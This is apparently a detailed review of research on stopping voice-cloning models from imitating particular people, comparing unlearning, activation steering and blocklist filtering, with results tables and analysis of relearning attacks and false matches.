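Protection against unseen models is limited because listeners must still recognise the speaker, so the protected recording still contains everything a person needs to do that. The perturbation works only because current models respond to details that people ignore. A model that responded to speech more as people do would not have this weakness. A protection method can avoid this limit only by also changing how the voice sounds to listeners, as RoVo partly does.

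## How is a model retrained to stop imitating a given voice?

Unlike a perturbation, speaker unlearning would also protect a person's old videos and any copies that strangers have saved.

Deleting a person's recordings from the training data and training the model again may not stop it from imitating their voice. Kim and colleagues tested this with VoiceBox. They trained one model on about 50,000 hours of audiobooks read by some 7,000 people, and another from scratch without ten randomly chosen readers. The average similarity between the clones and the ten speakers fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. Under the same verifier, two genuine recordings of one person have an average similarity of 0.66, and recordings of two different people average 0.09, so the second model's clones still matched the ten speakers about as well as one genuine recording of a person usually matches another.

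The ten speakers had contributed about 20 minutes each, less than 0.01% of the training data, and the model could learn to copy voices from everyone else's recordings. Training the original model further on the other speakers' recordings also did little, with similarity falling only to 0.675. When Lee and colleagues, who developed TruS, tried the same with F5-TTS, similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.656.

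Speech recognisers behave similarly, although their task doesn't require copying a voice. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) examined a recogniser retrained without certain speakers and found that its early layers still separated speakers with over 80% accuracy. The original recogniser separated them better, so training on a voice leaves some trace in the model, but much of the difference between voices is in the sound itself.

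This makes the usual definition of unlearning unsuitable for voice cloning. For language models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines successful unlearning as making the model behave like one retrained from scratch without the data, and most of the field uses retraining as its standard. An unlearning method for voice cloning that met this standard perfectly would protect nobody. The developer instead has to teach the model to recognise a forget speaker's clip and respond with a different voice. Lertpetchpun and colleagues call the task "speaker poisoning" rather than unlearning, because model poisoning also conditions a model against certain behaviour.

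### Why training against the voice ruins the speech

Researchers in other fields often use *gradient ascent* to make a model forget something. Ordinary training changes the model's weights to lower the loss. Gradient ascent instead changes them to raise the loss on the forget speakers' recordings, so that the model gets worse at reproducing them.

*Divergence maximisation* adds some protection for everyone else. The developer keeps a copy of the original model and trains the new one to match it on retain speakers and to differ from it on forget speakers:

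L = λ · KL(retain) − (1 − λ) · KL(forget)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs, and λ sets the balance between the two aims.

Both methods train the model to increase a quantity that has no upper limit. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so it shrinks in ordinary training but grows here. If the correct value is 0 and the model predicts 1, the gradient is 2. When the prediction reaches 10, the gradient is 20, so each step away from the correct value makes the next one larger. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate 10,000 times smaller than for their own method, but training still became unstable.

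Another problem is that the loss compares whole spectrograms, which contain the words, rhythm and timbre together, so noise raises the loss just as well as a different voice does. Gradient ascent lowered similarity to the forget speakers only to 0.402, and it damaged the cloning of retain speakers almost as much. Divergence maximisation lowered similarity to the forget speakers to 0.179, but the speech recogniser got 47% of the words wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to produce noise, rather than another voice, when given these speakers' clips.

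Researchers have since developed gentler versions of gradient ascent for language models, in which the updates shrink as the model moves away from its original behaviour. These might damage speech less, but they still wouldn't give the model another voice to use.

### Sample-Guided Unlearning

Kim and colleagues therefore give the model a target to imitate. The ideal training example would pair a forget speaker's clip with a recording of the same text in someone else's voice, with each sound occurring at the same moment in both. VoiceBox needs this alignment because it receives the text as a list of speech sounds, one for each hundredth of a second. No such recordings exist because two people never read a sentence with identical timing.

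*Sample-Guided Unlearning* (SGU) gets around this by joining two unrelated recordings:

1. Take a recording by a forget speaker and its text.
2. Choose a random recording by a retain speaker, with its own text.
3. Join the two recordings end to end, and join the texts in the same order.
4. Hide the retain speaker's part completely and leave the forget speaker's part visible.
5. Train the model to fill in the hidden part, using the real recording as the target.

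Retraining uses VoiceBox's usual loss. Normally the hidden speech has the same voice as the visible speech, so the model learns to copy the voice. In these examples the voice changes where the hidden speech begins, so the model learns not to use a forget speaker's voice to predict the voice that follows. About four-fifths of the training samples are ordinary recordings by retain speakers, included to preserve normal cloning.

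SGU has to hide the retain speaker's entire part of the joined recording, because hiding a stretch in the middle would expose the model to abrupt changes in tempo and rhythm, which it might learn to reproduce. In its original training, VoiceBox usually had speech on both sides of the gap. Here it has speech on only one side, and that speech comes from a different speaker than the hidden part.

### Teacher-Guided Unlearning

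*Teacher-Guided Unlearning* (TGU) uses the original model to generate the missing recordings. It relies on the random voices that VoiceBox produces when given only text. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) found in *Voicebox* that these voices were varied and realistic enough to train a speech recogniser. On two standard test sets, a recogniser trained only on VoiceBox's synthetic speech had error rates just 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points higher than one trained on real speech.

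TGU starts with two copies of the original model. One copy, the teacher, never changes, while the other, the student, becomes the new model. For each forget speaker's recording, the training goes as follows:

1. Give the teacher the text of the recording, with its timing, but no audio.
2. The teacher generates speech X̄, which has the right words and timing in a random voice.
3. Mix X̄ with random noise X₀ to get a point on the line between them, Xₜ = (1 − t) X₀ + t X̄.
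4. Give the student this mixture, the text and the visible part of the forget speaker's recording.
5. Adjust the student's weights so that it predicts the direction from the noise to X̄.

With *u* again standing for the student's prediction and *m* for the hidden part, the loss is the average of

L_forget = ‖ m ⊙ [ u(Xₜ, t, text, forget speaker's audio) − (X̄ − X₀) ] ‖²

This is VoiceBox's ordinary loss with the teacher's speech in place of the real recording. For retain speakers, the loss is unchanged and the target is the speaker's own speech. The total is

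L_total = 0.2 · L_retain + 0.8 · L_forget

The loss for forget speakers has four times the weight, but their recordings make up only about a fifth of the samples, so the two aims roughly balance. Both terms have a minimum that training can approach, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. Both targets are clear speech, so the student can't lower its loss by producing noise.

The main drawback of TGU is its computing time, because the teacher has to generate a new recording for every forget sample. Kim and colleagues used 32 evaluations of the network for each recording. In a 2026 follow-up, they report that 10,000 steps of TGU took 29 hours on two high-end graphics cards. At that speed, the 145,000 steps of the main 2025 experiment would take about two and a half weeks. SGU doesn't need to generate recordings because its targets already exist.

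### Why the replacement voice has to vary

Training the model to use one stock voice for every forget speaker would save much of this effort, but it would show an attacker that the model had recognised a forget speaker. Giving each forget speaker a separate fixed replacement voice would be worse, because the replacement would still identify the person and, like a constant shift in pitch, might be reversible.

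When the teacher picks a new random voice each time, the forget speaker's audio contains no information about the target. A network that minimises a squared error learns to predict the average of the possible targets, given everything in its input. Here the audio doesn't help with that prediction, so the best the student can do is ignore it:

u(Xₜ, t, text, forget speaker's audio) ≈ u_teacher(Xₜ, t, text)

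An ordinary network trained on random targets in this way would produce one blurred average of all the voices. A flow-matching model avoids this because its input also includes Xₜ, the partly formed speech. Once the noise begins to resemble a particular voice, the average over possible targets narrows to voices like that one, and the model continues toward them. Different starting noise therefore leads to a different voice.

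A perfectly trained student would respond to a forget speaker's clip as if it had received no clip, by speaking in a random voice. Kim and colleagues devised a measure of this randomness called spk-ZRF, and TGU scored highest on it of all the methods they tested.

### What the retraining achieved

Kim and colleagues held back about five minutes of speech from each forget speaker and tested the model on three-second clips from it. The retain speakers in the test were not in the training data, so their scores show whether the model could still imitate new voices. Word error rates are percentages.

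| Method | Similarity, forget speakers | Similarity, retain speakers | Word error rate, forget | Word error rate, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Retraining without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Further training without them | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Divergence maximisation | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2 | 5.2 |
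| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

SGU and TGU both stopped the imitation and kept the speech clear. But SGU reduced similarity by about a fifth for the speakers the model was still supposed to imitate, while TGU reduced it by less than 3%. SGU's larger loss may have occurred because its examples also taught the model that a voice can change partway through a recording.

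TGU's result for forget speakers is towards the upper end of the normal range for strangers. Only about a quarter of pairs of different people score above 0.17 under this verifier. The remaining similarity may have a harmless source, such as the sound quality that all audiobooks share. Comparing the forget speakers' clips with speech that the teacher generated without any clip would show how much of the similarity is harmless.

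Similarity to the forget speakers dropped within the first tenth of training. Similarity for retain speakers dropped at the same time and then slowly recovered, so most of the training went into restoring it. A short run can still be enough when there are few speakers to forget. With one forget speaker and 10,000 steps, TGU reached a similarity of 0.164 for that speaker and 0.624 for retain speakers.

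Spillover was larger when Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a VoiceBox model trained on a different collection, LibriTTS. After 10,000 steps, similarity for ten forget speakers fell from 0.503 to 0.184, but it also fell for retain speakers, from 0.610 to 0.548. Other groups have had less success. Lee and colleagues found that TGU on F5-TTS lowered similarity to the forget speakers only from 0.657 to 0.510.

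Retraining also made VoiceBox slightly worse at other tasks. When it regenerated a noisy stretch of a recording, the repaired speech had a similarity to the speaker of 0.641, down from 0.666 before retraining. When it generated speech without a clip, the output matched the variety of real voices slightly less well.

Kim and colleagues found that a generation setting affected how well the model forgot speakers. At each step, VoiceBox makes one prediction using the clip and the text and another using neither, and the setting controls how much it exaggerates the difference between them. Similarity to the forget speakers was 0.169 with the usual amount of exaggeration and 0.265 with none. The higher score is still too low for a good clone, but it indicates that the retrained model had not learned to ignore the clip completely. The operator of a hosted service can lock this setting, but someone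 who runs the model at home can change it.

All of these tests used audiobooks. A forget speaker's test clips came from the same collection as the training recordings, and probably often from the same microphone and room, so the model may have learned to recognise the recording conditions as well as the person. A scammer is more likely to have a phone video or a voicemail, and the tests do not show whether the model would recognise the speaker in either.

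### Removing a voice the model has never heard

Most people who ask a company to block their voice will not have been in its training data. Kim and colleagues tested SGU and TGU on one speaker who was absent from the training data, whom the original model imitated with a similarity of 0.678. TGU lowered this to 0.186 and SGU to 0.157, while similarity for retain speakers was 0.630 with TGU and 0.602 with SGU. Despite this test, Lee and colleagues later wrote that the two methods cannot handle people outside the training data.

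There is no obvious reason the method should fail for new speakers, since it changes how the model responds to a voice and doesn't depend on finding old data in the weights. People from the training data may even be harder. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspected this because models tend to copy such voices more accurately, and their experiments with StyleTTS2 confirmed it.

However, the developer needs recordings of the person for the retraining. Kim and colleagues had about 15 minutes of speech from each of their ten speakers, after setting aside the test material. A podcaster could easily supply that much. The teacher with a twenty-second video would have to make new recordings and send a company far more of her voice than she had ever published. The experiments don't show how little audio would be enough.

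### Models that cannot speak without a clip

TGU requires a teacher that can invent a voice, which many cloning models can't do. Le and colleagues point out that NaturalSpeech 2, from the same period as VoiceBox, always needs a clip.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted the method to StyleTTS2 by borrowing voices instead. The teacher receives a clip of a random retain speaker and produces a style vector, which becomes the target. Half of the time, the student receives a forget speaker's clip instead of the retain speaker's, but the target stays the same. If *z* is the student's style vector, the loss is

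L = ‖ z − z_retain ‖²

In another version, the target comes directly from StyleTTS2's style encoder, without a teacher.

They also tried adding a term that pushes the vector away from the forget speakers' voices:

L_push = max(0, ‖ z − z_retain ‖² − ‖ z − z_forget ‖² + 0.3)

Like gradient ascent, this term pushes the model away from a voice, but it falls to zero once the vector is closer to the retain speaker than to the forget speaker by a set margin. Even so, this term made some of StyleTTS2's speech harder to understand.

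If retraining with borrowed voices works as intended, a forget speaker's clip produces speech that resembles another real person, who may not have agreed to this. Using invented voices largely avoids this question of consent.

### Can further training bring the voice back?

Once a developer publishes the weights of a retrained model, anyone can train it further. Kim and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains the TGU model on recordings of all ten forget speakers and no other data.

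| Further training of the TGU model | Similarity, forget speakers | Similarity, retain speakers | Word error rate, forget | Word error rate, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 15 minutes of audio per speaker | 0.735 | 0.303 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 minute of audio per speaker | 0.162 | 0.226 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| *Original model, for comparison* | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

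With 15 minutes per speaker, the model could again imitate the ten voices, slightly more closely than the original model had, but it had largely lost its ability to imitate anyone else. With one minute per speaker, it lost that ability and still could not imitate the ten voices.

Kim and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot restore the original model. They argue that the 15-minute attack amounts to building an ordinary text-to-speech model for particular speakers, which the attacker could do with many other models. They consider one minute more realistic for a phone scam, and conclude that recovering a voice this way would not be feasible in practice.

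Their first point is correct but doesn't help the person whose voice the model can imitate again. A scammer who wants to imitate one woman doesn't need a model that can also imitate everyone else, so for that scammer the 15-minute attack succeeded completely.

The comparison with other models is more persuasive. If 15 minutes of speech is enough to train almost any speech model to copy a voice, the retrained VoiceBox gives an attacker no special advantage. To confirm this, researchers would have to check that the retrained model relearns the removed voice no faster than an ordinary model learns a new one.

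The one-minute result is weak evidence of safety. Kim and colleagues trained for 14,500 steps on ten minutes of speech in total. If the batches were as large as in their other experiments, the model went through the same recordings about 1,800 times. Similarity for retain speakers fell to 0.226, so the training had damaged the model's ability to use any clip, which may also be why the forget speakers' voices did not return. Running the same training on the original VoiceBox would have tested this. If that model had also become unable to imitate the ten voices, the failure would not have been due to unlearning.

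These two attempts don't cover everything an attacker might do. In their 2026 follow-up, Kim and colleagues call it an important open problem whether unlearned speech models can withstand deliberate fine-tuning. They also report a result that is a warning sign, although no attacker was involved. After TGU had removed one speaker, removing a second raised similarity to the first from 0.164 to 0.612, even though this second step used no recordings of the first speaker.

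### How unlearning has held up in other fields

Researchers have tested whether unlearning can be reversed much more thoroughly on language models, and have mostly found that it can. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that unlearning had seemed to remove. The experimenters concluded that current methods mainly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

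Fine-tuning can undo unlearning even when nobody intends it to. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), two popular unlearning methods lost their effect when the researchers trained the model on school mathematics or on sorting news articles by topic. *KUDA* (2026) reports that removed information can also return after fine-tuning on the data the model was meant to retain, or after storing the weights with less precision to save memory. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes such reversals as a severe problem for open-weights models, since anyone who downloads one can reverse the unlearning with very little training.

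The closest equivalent to TGU in language-model unlearning trains the model to give a substitute answer, such as "I don't know", to questions about the forgotten subject. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models treated with either this method or gradient ascent quickly recovered the original knowledge when retrained on it.

Results for image generators are slightly more mixed. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), objects that two well-known methods had erased came back in high quality after light fine-tuning. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) restored erased content with only a few images, but its attack was much less effective where the model had replaced the content more thoroughly.

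Unlearning probably can't remove much from a voice-cloning model. The attacker's clip supplies the voice, whereas a language model that has lost a dangerous fact would have to get it from somewhere else. The cloning model must also keep its general ability to copy voices, because retain speakers need it. TGU adds an exception to that ability. Removing the exception may take much less training than learning a voice from nothing, which would also explain why the first speaker's voice came back so easily in the 2026 follow-up.

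Speaker identity is easier to suppress in a speech recogniser than in a cloning model, because a recogniser only has to identify the words. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* weakened the traces of speaker identity in a recogniser's early layers, and the later layers worked without them. The same change would leave a cloning model unable to imitate anyone.

Retraining an open-weights model is at best a small obstacle to an attacker. Even if nobody could reverse the retraining, an attacker could still use the older version or another open model. Kim and colleagues hope that unlearning will encourage companies to release models they now keep private for fear of misuse. The recovery results give little support for that hope, at least until someone shows that a retrained model still can't imitate the removed voices after a more determined attack.

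Retraining makes more sense for a hosted service, whose customers can't alter the weights. The risk there comes from the company's own updates. Adding a language or improving the sound usually means more training, and results from language models suggest that this could make the model able to imitate a blocked voice again without anyone noticing. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that research on image generators has rarely examined whether erasure lasts through later fine-tuning. A company that promises to block a voice would need to test whether the model can imitate it after every update, which means keeping some recordings of the people who asked for their voices to be blocked.

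## Can a voice be blocked without retraining the model?

A company that runs its own cloning model can block a voice without changing the weights by intervening only when someone submits a forget speaker's clip. It can steer the model's activations during generation, or refuse or replace the clip before it reaches the model. Either way, the company can act on a new request to block a voice within minutes, and doing so doesn't unblock earlier ones.

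### How TruS steers the model away from a voice

Lee and colleagues built TruS for F5-TTS. It compares the activations of the speaker to be forgotten with those of an average speaker and removes the difference. Researchers have used similar methods to change the emotion of synthetic speech. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) uses steering to remove an accent while keeping the speaker's timbre.

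An activation X in F5-TTS depends on the layer ℓ and the generation step t. TruS works as follows:

1. Run the model on one clip from each of N retain speakers and average the activations. Lee and colleagues used 30 speakers.

   P(ℓ, t) = (1/N) · [X₁(ℓ, t) + … + X_N(ℓ, t)]

2. Run the model on the forget speaker's clip. The difference from the average, scaled to length 1, is the identity direction.

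   S(ℓ, t) = [X(ℓ, t) − P(ℓ, t)] / ‖X(ℓ, t) − P(ℓ, t)‖

3. Compute the cosine similarity c(ℓ, t) between X(ℓ, t) and P(ℓ, t), and average it over the steps to get one score per layer. Select the layers that score below

   τ = μ + kσ

   where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layers' scores. A low score means that the speaker differs strongly from the average there.

4. Within each selected layer, keep only the steps at which c(ℓ, t) is below that layer's own average.

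5. At the remaining layers and steps, subtract the part of the activation that lies along the identity direction.

   X′ = X − α (X · S) S, with α = 1.2

For example, suppose an activation had only two numbers, with X = (3, 4) for the forget speaker and P = (3, 1) for the average speaker. The difference is (0, 3), so S = (0, 1) and X · S = 4. TruS subtracts 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 from the second number, which gives X′ = (3, −0.8). The first number stays the same because the two speakers already match on it. The second falls below the average speaker's 1 because TruS subtracts 4.8, while the speakers differ by only 3.

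The identity direction comes from a single clip, so it may also contain the clip's mood, background noise and words. Averaging over 30 people largely cancels these details in P, but nothing cancels them in X.

### What TruS achieved

Lee and colleagues tested TruS on ten speakers from F5-TTS's training data and ten from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for the first group and from 0.668 to 0.488 for the second, so TruS works about equally well on speakers who weren't in the training data. The speech stayed clear, with word error rates of about 3.3% for both groups. This was a slight improvement for the first group, but the second group's rate rose from 2.0%.

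The test of whether emotion survives TruS used recordings of actors speaking with different emotions. The clones' emotional similarity to the clip barely changed, from 0.732 without TruS to 0.723 with it. But F5-TTS hardly copied these voices even without TruS, with a speaker similarity of only 0.217, compared with 0.131 with TruS. The test therefore doesn't show that emotion would survive if TruS had to suppress a close copy.

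The choice of which layers to steer may matter less than the design of TruS suggests. With k = 1, which Lee and colleagues chose, most layers usually fall below the threshold. Steering every layer gave a similarity of 0.462 for the training speakers and 0.491 for the others, close to the main results, though it raised the training speakers' word error rate to 3.7%. The number of retain speakers mattered more. Using 50 instead of 30 raised similarity for the training speakers from 0.477 to 0.525. Lee and colleagues compared these settings on the same forget speakers they used for the main results, so TruS may do slightly worse on new speakers.

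The TruS paper also didn't test a random direction as a control. In the VoxCPM2 experiments, even changes at right angles to the direction between two speakers lowered similarity to the original voice by 0.195, slightly more than the 0.18 for TruS. The models and the sizes of the changes differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But without a control, we can't tell how much of TruS's effect comes from finding the speaker's identity and how much from disturbing the model.

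### Is a similarity of 0.48 low enough?

A voice probably can't be blocked without retraining the model. To decide when a model has forgotten a voice, Kim and colleagues measured speaker similarity in 200 pairs of genuine recordings in their 2026 follow-up. Excluding outliers, pairs from different people scored at most 0.32, and pairs from the same person scored at least 0.46. They therefore count unlearning as a failure if a clone scores above 0.32 against the speaker the model was meant to forget. TruS fails by that standard, and its average clone scores within the range for genuine recordings of the same person.

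Those limits apply to Kim and colleagues' verifier, while Lee and colleagues cite ECAPA-TDNN for theirs. The VSMask and ClearMask tests used that type of verifier with an acceptance threshold of 0.25, so the average TruS clone would pass there too. Lee and colleagues don't report the share of clones that pass, and it can't be worked out from the average.

The TruS paper also reports results for F5-TTS retrained with Sample-Guided Unlearning, which lowered similarity for the training speakers to 0.106. That model had largely stopped copying anyone, so 0.106 is roughly what an unrelated voice scores. TruS lowered similarity about a third of the way from a normal clone's score to that level.

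TruS's replacement voice may also be too predictable. On spk-ZRF, Kim and colleagues' measure of randomness, TruS raised the score for the training speakers only from 0.925 to 0.929, while Sample-Guided Unlearning reached 0.959. TruS still generates speech from the forget speaker's clip and applies the same kind of subtraction each time, so an attacker might be able to learn how the altered voice differs from the real one and partly reverse the change, though nobody has tested this.

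### Why did Teacher-Guided Unlearning do so badly on F5-TTS?

Teacher-Guided Unlearning retrains a model to answer a clip of a speaker it should forget with a random voice. Lee and colleagues replicated it on F5-TTS using the original researchers' released code. The replication took 430 hours on two graphics cards and suppressed the voices less than TruS did. The table shows these results beside Kim and colleagues' results on VoiceBox. The two groups cite different verifiers, so the columns should not be compared with each other.

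| Method | VoiceBox, forget speakers | VoiceBox, retain speakers | F5-TTS, forget speakers | F5-TTS, retain speakers | Training time on F5-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 0.657 | 0.678 | – |
| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 | 0.106 | 0.290 | 48 hours |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 0.510 | 0.549 | 430 hours |
| TruS | – | – | 0.477 | 0.678 (assumed) | None |

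On F5-TTS, Teacher-Guided Unlearning lowered similarity by 0.147 for forget speakers and by 0.129 for retain speakers. The retraining made the model worse at copying voices in general, with little additional effect on the forget speakers.

The architecture may be responsible. F5-TTS receives plain text and predicts the timing itself, so the teacher's random-voice speech may not line up in time with the forget speaker's recording the way it does in VoiceBox. Lee and colleagues also don't report how well F5-TTS generates speech without a clip, which the teacher has to do.

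F5-TTS was also trained on Emilia, which is much more varied than the audiobooks in the VoiceBox experiments, and this may have made forget speakers harder to recognise. The retain speakers in the F5-TTS test came from LibriSpeech, so some of their loss in similarity could come from further training on a different kind of speech. This can explain only a small part of the loss, because training F5-TTS further on Emilia without the forget speakers lowered retain similarity only to 0.654.

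Lee and colleagues also had less reason than the method's inventors to make it perform well, since weak results from it make TruS look better. They don't report which training settings they tried, but they don't seem to have cut the training short, since 430 hours is close to the estimate of two and a half weeks for VoiceBox.

A poor implementation probably isn't the whole explanation, because another group also got weaker results on a different model. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted Teacher-Guided Unlearning to StyleTTS2, similarity for a single forget speaker fell only from 0.88 to 0.77, on a scale where unrelated voices score about 0.63. They changed the method considerably, so this isn't a direct replication either. The method most likely suits VoiceBox particularly well. Running Lee and colleagues' version on VoiceBox would show whether their implementation is sound.

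### Checking each clip against a list

The simplest way to block a voice is to keep recordings of everyone who has opted out and compare each incoming clip with them. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested this on StyleTTS2. If a speaker verifier scored the clip's similarity to any stored recording above 0.86, the system replaced the clip with one of a randomly chosen speaker who had not opted out.

With one person on the list, similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.63 for the forget speaker and from 0.87 to 0.63 for retain speakers. A replaced clip scores 0.63, so the filter must have replaced nearly every clip. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues gave the filter each speaker's correct identity, similarity was again 0.63 for the forget speaker but stayed at 0.87 for retain speakers, which shows that the filter failed only at recognising people.

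The threshold was a poor choice. It comes from the sample code in Microsoft's *WavLM-Base-Plus for Speaker Verification*, the verifier's documentation, where Microsoft adds that the best threshold depends on the dataset. The rule also gives a false match many chances. If a stranger's clip had a 3% chance of matching any one recording, and the list held 100 recordings of the forget speaker, the filter would flag the stranger with a probability of

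1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

if the comparisons were independent. Real comparisons overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but averaging a person's recordings into a single embedding would avoid much of the problem.

The verifier may have been weak too. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested several verifiers on recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. The StyleTTS2 filter's verifier identified the right actor in only 27% of clips, compared with 87% for ECAPA-TDNN and 97% for a model trained on Japanese voice actors. Kato suspects it scored low because its embeddings bunch together, though the way the test processed its output may also explain the low score.

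Better verifiers still make many mistakes with a long list. Kato compared genuine clips from 65 unlisted actors with a list of about 1,100 actors. ECAPA-TDNN wrongly matched 49% of the clips to someone on the list, and the specialised model wrongly matched 17.5%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more listed people through. With a list of about 495 actors and false alarms held to 1%, the specialised model correctly identified 47% of listed actors' clips, and ECAPA-TDNN identified 12%.

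Voice actors are an unusually hard case because they perform many characters, and Kato found several times fewer errors among the general public. But voice actors are also among the people most likely to ask a company to block their voices. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would affect 10,000 people a day on a service that receives a million clips a day, each from a different user.

An attacker could also add a perturbation that misleads the filter's verifier but not the cloning model, the reverse of what a protector does. The provider could counter this by checking the generated speech, which has to sound like the target to be useful, but synthetic voices are harder to match. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, Kato's specialised model recognised 57% of clones from Seed-VC and 35% of those from another model. Setting the threshold on synthetic speech instead of real recordings might improve this.

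### What the provider has to store and control

Like a filter, TruS needs to recognise forget speakers, because it should run only on their clips. Lee and colleagues assume that the service can do this and don't test it. The retain similarity of 0.678 in their results is therefore the original model's score. With a filter that flagged nearly everyone, as the one on StyleTTS2 did, TruS would alter nearly everyone's voice.

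Once a service has recognised a forget speaker, refusing the clip stops the imitation completely, whereas steering with TruS leaves a similarity of about 0.48. Steering may be better for a customer whom the service flags by mistake, because they still get speech that partly resembles their own voice. It may also make the block less obvious to an attacker, who might otherwise edit the clip until the service accepts it.

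Both methods require the provider to keep a voice sample or embedding of each person for as long as the block lasts. TruS can work from a single recording, so the teacher with the twenty-second video could use it without recording anything new. But she would have to let a company keep her biometric data to stop it from using her voice. Kim and colleagues call a similar conflict in retraining the "data retention paradox", because people who ask a company to erase their data may have to let the company keep it.

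Some providers have privacy rules that prevent them from keeping a blocklist. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish cloning service that computes speaker embeddings in memory and never stores them. For instant clones, it relies on the user's statement that the speaker has agreed. A blocklist would require the service to store embeddings of people who opted out and compare every customer's clip with them. The service already asks for separate consent to a biometric comparison for its professional clones.

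The provider also has to control the running model. Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can bypass both filtering and TruS. Neither changes the model, so an attacker can run it without them and doesn't need the further training that might undo Teacher-Guided Unlearning. F5-TTS, which Lee and colleagues used to test TruS, is free to download.

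## How many voices can be removed, and what happens to people who sound alike?

A company that lets people opt out of voice cloning could receive thousands of requests over several years. Some would come from people whose sister or twin wants to keep using the service. Most experiments on speaker unlearning have removed at most ten randomly chosen voices, all at once.

### From one speaker to a hundred

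On VoiceBox, removing more speakers made little difference to Teacher-Guided Unlearning. Kim and colleagues (2025) measured an average similarity to the forget speakers of 0.164 with one speaker, 0.159 with three and 0.169 with ten, while retain similarity stayed between 0.62 and 0.64. With Sample-Guided Unlearning, retain similarity fell from 0.586 with one speaker to 0.566 with three and 0.523 with ten. The ten-speaker figures match those of the main experiment, which ran for 145,000 steps, while the one- and three-speaker runs took 10,000. The longer training may have hidden some of the added difficulty of removing ten speakers.

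Lertpetchpun and colleagues went further and removed 1, 15 and 100 speakers from StyleTTS2. They compared their teacher-guided retraining with encoder-guided retraining, which takes its targets directly from the style encoder. They tried each version with and without a triplet loss, an extra term that pushes the output away from the forget speakers' voices.

They measured success by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen clone of a retain speaker is closer to its own reference clip than a randomly chosen clone of a forget speaker is to its own. A score of 0.5 means the model treats both groups alike, and 1 means every retain speaker's clone is closer than every forget speaker's.

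| Method | 1 forget speaker | 15 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Teacher-guided with triplet loss | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Encoder-guided with triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Perfect filtering | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The best retraining score fell from 0.95 to 0.77 and then to 0.64. Perfect filtering, which replaces every forget speaker's clip with a retain speaker's, did equally well at every forget-set size because it doesn't require the model to recognise anyone.

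The 0.95 overstates how well the method worked with one speaker. It is higher than the score for perfect filtering because the triplet loss pushed similarity down to 0.48, well below the 0.63 for an unrelated voice. The speech also got worse, with a word error rate of 7.9% instead of 2.7% and a predicted quality of 3.4 out of 5 instead of 4.3. Without the triplet loss, the encoder-guided version barely changed between 1 and 15 speakers and declined mostly between 15 and 100.

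With 100 forget speakers, the teacher-guided version became slightly worse at copying everyone. Compared with the original model, similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.79 for retain speakers and from 0.88 to 0.78 for forget speakers. The encoder-guided version did better at all three sizes, probably because the teacher's generated vectors are noisier targets than the encoder's.

When the speakers to be forgotten were outside the training data, the best AUC was 0.99 for one speaker and 0.81 for 15, but the method that reached 0.81 had a word error rate of 18% for those speakers. Lertpetchpun and colleagues had only 73 speakers outside the training data, so they could not test forgetting 100.

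### How crowded is the space of voices?

Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute the decline to crowding. Suppose a single number described a voice, and two forget speakers had the values 4 and 7. Moving the first speaker's output from 4 to 6 makes it less like that speaker's voice but brings it close to the second speaker's. Each additional forget speaker leaves fewer safe values. A real style vector has many dimensions, which give it more room to move, but natural voices occupy only part of that space, and the speech deteriorates when the vector leaves that part.

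Crowding also affects retain speakers, because a longer list of forget speakers makes it more likely that a given customer sounds like someone on it. In *Voice Biometrics Security*, Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019) measured how often a speaker verifier accepts the most similar of many strangers as the target speaker. With 1,000 strangers of the target's own sex, this happened in 12–28% of cases, even at a strict threshold that weighted a false acceptance ten times as heavily as a false rejection. At a lenient threshold, their statistical model predicted a rate of 95–98% for 100,000 strangers. Newer verifiers separate voices better, so the exact rates are out of date, but the risk still grows with the number of people.

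Crowding may not be the only reason for the decline on StyleTTS2. Lertpetchpun and colleagues trained for 60,000 steps regardless of the number of forget speakers, and half of the examples used a forget speaker's clip. With 100 forget speakers, each one therefore appeared in about a hundredth as many examples as a single forget speaker would. Training longer with 100 speakers would show how much of the decline came from having fewer examples of each.

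### What the worst-case score can show

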